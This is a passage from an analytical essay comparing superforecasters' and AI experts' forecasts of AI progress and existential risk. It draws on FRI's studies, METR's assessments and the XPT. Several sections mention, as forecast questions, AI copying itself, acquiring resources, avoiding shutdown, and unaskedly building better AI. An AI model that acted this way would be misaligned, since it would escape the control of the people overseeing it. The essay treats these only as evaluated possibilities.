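After the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate itself. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and governments were starting to react.

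Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed: that they had not understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they had different views of the world in general.

#### Understanding and short-term expectations

The two groups mostly understood each other's arguments. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists looked much like those the other side had written for itself. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The sceptics had understood most of the case for worry, but perhaps not this argument, which reverses their own point about long chains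 of argument.

Different expectations for 2030 did not explain much of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of that would come from the concerned participant worrying less if METR found no such abilities.

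The forecasts themselves are more useful here than the cruxes, because several of them concern what AI will be able to do and how suddenly it will improve. These are the group medians:

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
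| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| A robot builds a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI and puts it to use | 10% | 2% |
| The computing power needed for a top score on a major AI test falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |
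| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% |

The sceptics were not generally pessimistic about AI's abilities. They gave AI slightly higher odds of success in programming than the concerned group did, and twice the odds in mathematics, where the problems included the Riemann hypothesis.

The sceptics' estimates were lowest, relative to the other group's, on events that would mean a jump in the pace of change. A hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month is hard to imagine unless AI is improving itself, and participants on both sides tended to read the question that way. The pattern in the estimates is consistent with doubt about sudden change being separate from doubt about AI. It is not perfect, since the sceptics also gave low odds on robots, and the question about AI writing AI is partly about control. Someone who expects companies to supervise such work closely would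 answer no even if she believed AI could improve itself.

#### The year 2450

Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

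The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be among the most important and take much longer to automate, as has happened with driverless cars. Physical skills might lag behind mental ones, and without physical skills an AI would have difficulty controlling resources. AI might also learn less and less from reading, and need something more like human senses. Some sceptics expected that society would decide against using powerful AI widely, or that doing so would cost too much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed was 20 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

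The concerned participants expected the remaining gap to shrink quickly once AI reached human level. One wrote that automated research would create a loop in which better AI did more research and so produced better AI. The groups disagreed less about whether AI would catch up with people than about what would happen in the years after it did. The sceptics thought the last 5 per cent of fields could take centuries, while the concerned group expected AI's abilities in the other 95 per cent to help it master the rest.

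The 405-year difference is easy to over-interpret. The group had eleven people, so its median is one person's answer, the sixth-earliest, and nobody has shown that people can forecast over such periods. FRI also defined displacement as AI having at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to do all scientific research by 2060 and the economy to grow at 20 per cent a year, and still answer 2450 because she thinks people will keep control of AI.

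#### Demonstrations and theories

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many disagreements went beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely prove right. Three of them said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the long chain of events needed for human extinction. The concerned group started from the fact that many animal species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

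The result of multiplying a chain of probabilities also depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as normal. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, described the sceptics' method as "default-success". A sceptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies the probabilities and gets a low number. Teshi's own side used "default-failure", listing what must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 80 per cent each, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent by the first method and 67 per cent by the second.

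The conditional forecasts give some support to the idea that the sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory. If METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI safe, the median sceptic's estimate would not change, while the median concerned participant's would drop from 25 to 2 per cent. But the concerned side was to choose those experts, so the sceptics may have distrusted the panel more than theory. They also spent only about ten minutes thinking about that question.

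Each group paid most attention to the views of people like itself. Of the questions due by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their risk estimates. The most informative for the concerned group was whether five well-known safety researchers would halve theirs. That change would not have affected the median sceptic's estimate.

### Arguing against precedent

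A preference for short arguments might come from temperament, but the difference between the groups could also come from the topic. One commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which usually takes several steps, while someone who predicts no break can just cite the historical record. On this view, the concerned group used long arguments because their claim required them, and would use short ones if the historical record supported it.

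Another commenter accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group much. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever makes them long, and that this one had not persuaded careful people with good forecasting records. On this view, forecasters get no credit for defending a difficult position well. The objection has some force, but it depends on the assumption that a good record on questions that resolve within about a year also shows good judgement about longer arguments.

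The number of steps a forecaster writes down is a poor guide to the forecast's uncertainty. A forecast of no change also depends on many conditions, because every possible cause of change must fail. The forecaster can leave those conditions unlisted if the causes have been failing for a long time and nothing new has appeared. The sceptics' case therefore depends on whether the past record would look different if the feedback loop were a real possibility.

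In the simple model, while people do the research and their number grows at a constant rate, software growth settles at λ/β times that rate. Both sides would therefore expect steady progress in the past, so seeing it is little evidence of what will happen when AI does the work. Computer chips are a better precedent for the sceptics. Engineers have long used better chips to run better design tools and so make still better chips, and this loop did not lead to explosive growth. Chan and colleagues reply that AI may differ in how much of the work it would take over from people. That may be right, but nobody has yet seen a technology take over that much, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for a demonstration.

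Comparing the same people on other subjects would help show whether their differences come from temperament or from the topic. A third commenter objected that FRI could not call the difference a general "worldview" without knowing whether the concerned group trusts long arguments about anything besides AI. The existing evidence is mixed. In the XPT, superforecasters also gave lower forecasts than experts for space colonies and carbon capture, which fits a general caution about big changes. But both would also be breaks with the past, so these forecasts cannot show whether the caution came from the forecaster or from the kind of claim. In LEAP, superforecasters expected more than experts from AI-discovered drugs, which is hard to explain by a fixed temperament.

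### From risk to acceleration

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues measured opinions about danger, which are an unreliable guide to opinions about speed. If computing needs fell a hundredfold in a month, the sceptics' median estimate of existential risk would rise only to 0.3 per cent and the concerned group's to 32 per cent. The sceptics would have seen strong evidence of the loop and would still think disaster very unlikely. Of the 22 participants, ten thought explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Some argued that an AI could transform the economy only if people had learned to control it.

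The question on explosive growth by 2070 was the study's most direct measure of acceleration, and participants spent about an hour on it. The sceptics' forecasts were all 11.2 per cent or lower, and the concerned participants' were all 15 per cent or higher. But FRI had picked the two groups for their opposite views on risk. In the XPT's follow-up survey, AI specialists gave the same event by that date a 15 per cent chance, about a third of the concerned group's median, while superforecasters gave it 3.8 per cent, close to the sceptics. The 41-point gap between the two groups' medians therefore exaggerates the usual distance between superforecasters and AI specialists, mainly because the concerned group's forecasts were much higher than the specialists'.

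METR's pilot tests this more directly because its questions were about the speed of AI research itself. If superforecasters discounted every step of the argument more heavily than experts did, much of the gap between the groups should remain when both assume that one step is true. But the gap on threefold acceleration almost closed when both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than people.

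Superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed when told to suppose that AI could replace human researchers altogether. Even when they assumed the acceleration itself would happen, they disagreed about extreme events such as world energy use doubling within a year. Distrust of sudden change therefore seems to explain little of their disagreement about whether AI research will speed up by 2029, and considerably more of their disagreement about how a large speedup would affect the rest of the world.

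## Who becomes an AI expert, who becomes a superforecaster, and what each can see

FRI counted both the concerned participants in its 2023 debate and the AI specialists in the XPT's follow-up survey as domain experts. But the two groups' forecasts of explosive growth by 2070 were further apart than those of the specialists and the superforecasters. So the size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on which experts a study includes, and perhaps on how people become AI experts.

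### Opinions that come before expertise

Suppose 1,000 people know the same amount about AI, and 200 of them expect rapid acceleration. Someone who thinks AI is about to transform the world has a strong reason to make a career of forecasting it, so suppose 10 per cent of the 200 do, but only 2 per cent of the other 800. Then 20 people who expect rapid acceleration become AI forecasters, along with 16 who don't. Career choice alone has raised the share who expect rapid acceleration from 20 per cent of the original group to 56 per cent of the forecasters.

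The ratio of believers to doubters starts at 1 to 4. Believers enter at five times the doubters' rate, so the ratio among entrants is 5 to 4. If believers are also twice as likely to answer a survey about AI, the ratio among respondents becomes 10 to 4, which means 71 per cent of respondents are believers.

Nobody has measured the real entry rates, so the example shows only that selection alone could produce a large gap. It doesn't show who is right, since the 200 may have had good reasons for their view before they entered the field.

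The expectation of acceleration is older than AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production in the 1900s and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity" was coming, though he conceded that nobody could yet predict the technical steps. Fisher and Severini think this tradition shaped how many technical experts see AGI. Some of those experts presumably expected acceleration before they entered the field, but others may have picked up the idea from colleagues.

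Selection can also make progress look slower than it is. In August 2025, METR began an experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers, which required them to do some of their work without AI. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to give up the tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that this probably made the measured speedup too low, since the people who gain most from AI are likely the least willing to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

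### How the studies found their experts

The experts in METR's 2025 pilot resembled the entrants in the example. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant subject and three more had done research in machine learning. The other three presumably qualified by forecasting AI progress, which all eight had done to some extent. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general.

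FRI recruited the concerned group in the 2023 debate through referrals from staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and from members of the effective altruism movement. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats danger from AI as one of its main causes. Because FRI chose the group for their worry about AI, their forecasts are weak evidence of how common such views are among AI experts.

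Publications seem to have mattered more in choosing experts for the XPT. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and who blogs as Bayesian Investor. He thought FRI had chosen experts who had "some sort of respectable publication" on one of the threats, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed people with that expertise.

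Murphy and colleagues searched much more widely for LEAP's experts. They took computer scientists from lists of the most-cited authors and of the best-rated papers at leading conferences. They found economists through citations, conferences on AI and an existing panel of prominent economists. Industry members had contributed to leading AI models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and policy members did research at influential institutions. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 172 people recommended by other invitees. Because recommendations can fill a panel with like-minded friends, they required recommended candidates to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or to have enough academic citations, but this excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

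The gap between the groups is widest where the experts were selected most narrowly. The concerned group's median forecast for explosive growth by 2070 was about twenty times the sceptics'. In METR's pilot, the experts' forecast for threefold acceleration was two and a half times the superforecasters', while in LEAP's first waves the groups were statistically indistinguishable on most forecasts. Different questions might explain the contrast between the pilot and LEAP, since LEAP's early questions were more about the use of AI than the speed of AI research. Timing cannot explain it, because FRI launched LEAP two months before METR published the pilot.

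Two comparisons avoid this problem because the question stayed the same. The concerned group thought explosive growth by 2070 was far more likely than the XPT's AI specialists did, and the specialists' forecast for 2100 fell sharply after more of them answered. In both cases, the less selectively chosen group of experts gave a much lower forecast.

#### Who agrees to take part

Even a broad list of candidates can produce a skewed panel if people with certain views are more likely to join. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists, about 7 per cent took part. The rate was 11 per cent for policy researchers but only 3.5 per cent in industry, where 57 of 1,640 people joined. If 20 per cent of those 1,640 expected rapid acceleration, and they joined at a rate of 7 per cent while the others joined at 2.6 per cent, then 40 per cent of the 57 members would expect rapid acceleration.

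Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who were underrepresented on the panel relative to the original list. Their main conclusions stayed the same. But reweighting can use only characteristics known for everyone on the list. If two engineers have similar careers and only the one who expects rapid progress joins, reweighting can't account for the other's missing views.

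Earlier surveys suggest that experts who respond differ from those who don't. According to Murphy and colleagues, a 2014 survey found that people working on the theory of AI were more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's effects. In another survey, published in 2018, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and people with those traits tended to expect human-level AI sooner. The first bias would make experts as a whole look more worried than they are, and the second would make their forecasts look faster.

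### Whether closeness to AI is enough

LEAP's industry staff and computer scientists did not give systematically higher forecasts than its economists, as they should have if working near AI made people expect faster progress. The few differences FRI found between professions were close to what chance would produce. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and the rest to each forecaster's own uncertainty. Most of that disagreement must lie within professions, because the professions differ so little on average.

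This result has limits. Economists did give lower forecasts than AI experts for growth in the 2040s, a question where their own expertise is most relevant. The "industry" category is also broad. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when FRI launched the panel, too few to show whether people at the leading companies think differently from everyone else.

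A larger body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest of its kind. The respondents are experts by any ordinary standard, since they build and test AI systems for a living.

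Their forecasts were not especially fast. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 such researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

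Superforecasters seem to have been less cautious than these researchers. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. That puts their 50 per cent date before 2040, at least fourteen years earlier than the conference authors' median. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's easier criterion, which counted substantial help, and LEAP's members had also seen several more months of progress. Still, if working close to the technology were enough to produce fast forecasts, the conference authors should have given much earlier dates than superforecasters, who earned their reputation by forecasting elections and wars.

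One reason may be that AI research is divided into narrow specialities. An engineer who improves a robot's grip can publish at a top conference without following language models or thinking about when they will do mathematics. People also become AI researchers because the work is interesting or well paid, so belief in acceleration should have less influence on who enters the field than on who joins the small group that studies AI timelines.

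Several of these influences affect the people who forecast the fastest progress. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of LEAP's experts rejected. Someone who founds a company to build AGI probably already expected it to arrive early. The founder then sees unreleased models and needs investors to share the expectation. Selection, information and self-interest all push company leaders toward earlier forecasts, so one cannot tell from those forecasts how much each contributes.

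### What a forecasting tournament selects for

Superforecasters were also selected, through the IARPA tournament. Its questions stayed open for about three months on average, and in that time most governments survive and most borders stay the same. Two imaginary volunteers, Dan and Eve, each answer 100 questions about whether something will change. Dan always puts the chance of change at 10 per cent, and Eve always puts it at 30 per cent. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

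| | Dan (always 10%) | Eve (always 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change happens on 10 of 100 questions | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Change happens on 40 of 100 questions | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The organisers of a tournament with few surprises would pick Dan. If they later ask him about a field in which change is common, he will do worse than the volunteer they passed over, and they could not have predicted this from his record.

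The real superforecasters did much better than Dan. They could tell which questions were likely to bring change, and their scores averaged 0.07 by the last week of a question. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability could match that only if fewer than four questions in a hundred brought change. Tournaments also rewarded people who revised their forecasts quickly in response to news. This may help explain why superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts did between 2025 and 2026. A lasting bias towards the status quo would have made them revise less.

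The tournament may also have selected for temperament, since a contest that requires careful revisions over several years would tend to keep conscientious people. In the 2023 debate, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. They suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and it isn't obvious that conscientious people should expect slower progress.

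Selection at the survey stage looks much weaker for superforecasters than for experts. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 of them, about nine in ten, joined LEAP, so the panel's forecasts must be close to what all 67 would have said. Only one in fourteen expert candidates agreed to join, so the expert panel's forecasts may not be close to what all the candidates would have said.

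### What people inside a company can see

Experts who work at AI companies also use new models before the public does and know how much of the research AI is already doing. The most thorough outside check on what they know is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

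The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

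METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the doubling extends to messier work.

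Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. A superforecaster who reads the published version learns METR's conclusion but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

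According to METR, even those who saw the evidence were unsure what it meant. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as uncertain as METR's about how to combine it. Employees' impressions are not a good substitute for records either. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff about their use of AI gave little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get.

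An example from the summer of 2026 partly shows how much an insider gained from private access. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. An outsider reading the public sentence could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. This was a real disadvantage, though the company could have removed it by adding a sentence with its estimate.

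Private information of this kind explains little of the gap that FRI measured up to 2025. The acceleration METR describes began around October 2025, after the XPT, the 2023 debate and METR's pilot had all finished. Few of the experts had inside access either. The 20 LEAP members at the five leading companies made up about 6 per cent of its expert panel, and removing them would hardly change the median. Private evidence could matter more from 2026, because the companies' internal results now bear directly on whether AI speeds up research.

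### Money, reputation and peers

Many employees of AI companies own shares whose value depends on investors expecting rapid progress. This could lead them to forecast faster progress without intending to mislead, since people more easily believe what benefits them financially. But LEAP's industry members did not forecast systematically faster progress than its economists or policy researchers. LEAP also pays its members for accuracy, which gives them at least a small incentive to resist this bias.

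A company can also have reasons to understate its speed. In its August report, a safety document, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had reached an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The more cautious public wording therefore erred towards slow progress, whereas people who suspect companies of hype would expect the opposite. This may have been ordinary caution about an uncertain number.

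Every side accuses others of self-interest, but this does very little to settle the disagreement. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some company heads warn about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Hinton attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Both were talking about danger, and neither explanation helps us judge whether a forecast of AI's speed is correct.

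Reputation may matter more than money to the people in these studies. A commenter on FRI's summary of the 2023 debate argued that AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting they had been too sceptical. But superforecasters' standing depends on their scores, and the Brier score penalises a bold forecast that fails more heavily than a moderate one that fails.

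Both groups also watch their own peers. In the 2023 debate, a strong crux for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds, and one for the concerned group was whether well-known safety researchers would. Watching peers can be good reasoning, because a respected colleague who changes her mind may have noticed something, but it can also keep two groups' forecasts apart after the evidence has changed. Suppose ten superforecasters all say 8 per cent, and new evidence privately convinces each of them that 20 per cent is right. If each gives equal weight to her own judgement and the group's last median, they will say 14 per cent in the next survey, then 17, then 18.5. A researcher who compared them with experts at 20 per cent in the first of those surveys would report a six-point gap, even though the two groups no longer disagreed about the evidence.

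Peers' opinions deserve this much weight only if they draw on separate information. Ten forecasters who have read and discussed the same article have little more evidence than one careful reader, but their agreement can feel like ten independent confirmations. AI safety researchers who share funders, conferences and online forums also risk mistaking agreement for independent confirmation.

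## What generalist forecasters know about the technology

Superforecasters who talk mostly to one another may share gaps in knowledge. They earned their reputations forecasting elections, wars and prices, subjects on which an attentive newspaper reader can forecast about as well as a specialist. AI may be different, because an attentive reader in 2022 could easily have missed how fast it was improving. At least one superforecaster in the XPT thinks many of his colleagues did miss it.

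### What participants noticed

Peter McCluskey wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with one forecaster who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed this forecaster to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that they had similar doubts that never came up.

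McCluskey understood the suspicion, because someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. He believed that the field had switched to understating its progress, which is unusual for any industry, but in 2022 he had little evidence for this he could put into words. An expert participant commented on his account that quite a few people had raised their risk estimates after hearing considerations that were new to them, although the overall change was small.

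In this account, the experts do not seem much better informed. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he wondered whether the changes of mind during the tournament were mostly "the blind leading the blind". If ignorance lowered the superforecasters' estimates, it probably lowered some of the experts' too.

Ezra Karger of FRI responded to criticism of this kind in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He had read the discussions as they happened, and said that some were excellent while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not tell how common each kind was. He called the experts a convenience sample, made up of people willing to give four months to the project. He also said he would now ask fewer questions,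 which agrees with McCluskey's view that the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. But Karger added that critics can say of any study that the participants should have thought for longer.

### Forecasts of algorithms and spending

Forecasts of AI inputs, such as computing budgets and algorithms, are a better test of whether superforecasters understand the technology than anyone's impressions. Superforecasters can understand the technology well and still doubt that it will transform the economy, but if they don't understand it, their forecasts of these inputs should be inaccurate too.

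The XPT asked about algorithmic progress and spending. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to get the same result. Researchers measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so progress of 0.2 a year makes algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient each year (10^0.2). The spending question covered the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. Hadshar compared the answers with the default inputs of a 2023 model from Epoch AI, which extrapolated past trends. The last two rows below compound the middle of each range over ten years.

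| | Superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35m | $60m | $60m |
| Algorithmic progress a year, in orders of magnitude | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Growth in spending a year | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Algorithmic gain over ten years | 28-fold | 79-fold | 20,000-fold |
| Growth in spending over ten years | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 130-fold |

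Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large ones. The middle of the superforecasters' range for algorithms is 0.145 orders of magnitude per year, and the middle of Epoch's is 0.43. Over ten years, the first gives a factor of 10^1.45, or about 28, and the second gives a factor of 10^4.3, or about 20,000.

The experts were much closer to the superforecasters than to Epoch. Multiplying the two ten-year gains gives 65-fold growth for superforecasters, 260-fold for experts and about 2.6 million-fold for Epoch. The two XPT groups therefore differed by a factor of 4, and the experts and Epoch by a factor of about 10,000. About a third of these experts specialised in threats other than AI and had no special reason to know the figures. Still, whatever kept the superforecasters' forecasts low seems to have affected most of the experts too.

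#### How much of this was ignorance

Much of the gap between the XPT forecasts and Epoch's estimates comes from the questions forecasters were asked. FRI inferred algorithmic progress from a question about ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By May 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known earlier system, with 44 times less computing power. One XPT team described this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which is about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster who knew this record and extended it would have landed at the top of the experts' range and near the bottom of Epoch's. Epoch's range covered language as well as vision and drew on research published after the XPT closed.

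The superforecasters still expected smaller gains than the ImageNet trend implied, and the teams' written reasons suggest why some participants expected less. One team wrote that a 44-fold gain is "very hard to sustain" and that such rates usually fall back towards the average. Another noticed that nobody was submitting entries to the public efficiency leaderboard. These forecasters had looked up the facts and then applied their usual caution about fast trends.

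The spending ranges cover different periods. FRI calculated the XPT's growth rates as 26-year averages, from forecasts for 2024 and 2050. At 91.4 per cent a year, a $60 million training run would cost about $1,300 trillion by 2050, roughly ten times what the world now produces in a year. Nobody who understood AI would have given that rate as a 26-year average. The lower end of Epoch's range, 34 per cent, leads to about $120 billion, which is at least conceivable, but the superforecasters' $35 million growing at 11 per cent reaches only about $530 million. Their starting point was low too. According to Astral Codex Ten, a leak later put the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at $63 million.

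Some of the mistakes about spending came from people who had read the technical literature. One team cited a DeepMind paper from earlier in 2022 suggesting that developers would run short of training text, and concluded that GPT-4 would not be much larger than DeepMind's existing model Chinchilla. More technical reading would not obviously have helped this team, because its low forecast came from a technical argument. Others observed that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million or that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and one team wondered whether the recent spending had just been researchers showing off.

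Discussion may even have made the specialists' forecasts worse. McCluskey reports that domain experts cut their median forecast of spending in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament, while his own was $12 billion. That median may come from very few specialists, since 33 superforecasters and only two domain experts answered a neighbouring question on computing power. He suspects that this imbalance created mild peer pressure. By the end, the participants most worried about AI expected the largest experiment in 2030 to cost $156 million and the sceptics expected $100 million, a small gap given how much they disagreed about the danger.

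#### From inputs to dates

Hadshar also put each group's forecasts into Epoch's model, which estimates when AI will have had enough training to be transformative. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Lower forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress can therefore make the model's median date decades later.

These inputs cannot explain most of the superforecasters' doubt, however. With their own inputs, the model gives a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly they said 3.75 per cent. For the experts, the model gives 65 per cent, and they said 16. The survey defined transformative AI as raising world output by 15 per cent in a year, so both groups must have doubted either the model or that the AI it forecasts would have that effect. The inputs also do not explain most of the gap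 between the groups. Replacing the superforecasters' inputs with the experts' multiplies the model's odds by about 1.6, but the odds in the experts' direct answers were nearly five times the superforecasters'.

### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

One technical mistake could slow a forecast even when the forecaster has the latest figures. Suppose AI systems scored 2 per cent on a difficult test last year and 4 per cent this year. It is tempting to expect 6 per cent next year. But scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while nearly every question is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again as the score nears its maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the curve with the formula

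score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α measures how steeply the score climbs. It follows that equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Going from 2 to 4 per cent changes the odds from 1 in 49 to 1 in 24, slightly more than doubling them. Going from 10 to 20 per cent changes them from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25. The two steps are almost the same size, though the first adds two points and the second adds ten.

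If capability keeps rising at the same rate, the two ways of extending the record soon part:

| Years after the 2% score | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% |

On the straight line, the score takes 24 years to reach 50 per cent. On the curve, it takes about five and a half.

People who follow AI closely do use the curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 2 per cent for those who answered before a new model came out and 24 per cent for those who answered after. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Some respondents also cited the steep part of the curve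 on a programming test, where the median forecast of 88 per cent was seven points too high. Knowing the technology helped less in forecasting its commercial effects, since the same people expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

It is much less clear that superforecasters assumed steady progress while experts assumed accelerating progress. If they had, the two groups should have forecast very different AI test scores for 2030. Astral Codex Ten quotes a statement about the XPT that there was "little or no separation" between them on three such questions, though superforecasters gave lower probabilities to the scores AI had reached by 2025. McCluskey took the statement to mean that the groups disagreed about what high scores prove. One forecaster might think a system that passes every test is close to general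 intelligence, while another might think developers have just tuned it to pass tests.

A straight line is sometimes a reasonable model of AI progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the record scores on several tests from 2020 to 2025. An S-shaped curve fitted best on two tests of academic knowledge, but a straight line fitted best on two mathematics tests, clearly on one and barely on the other. Each fit used only seven to ten points.

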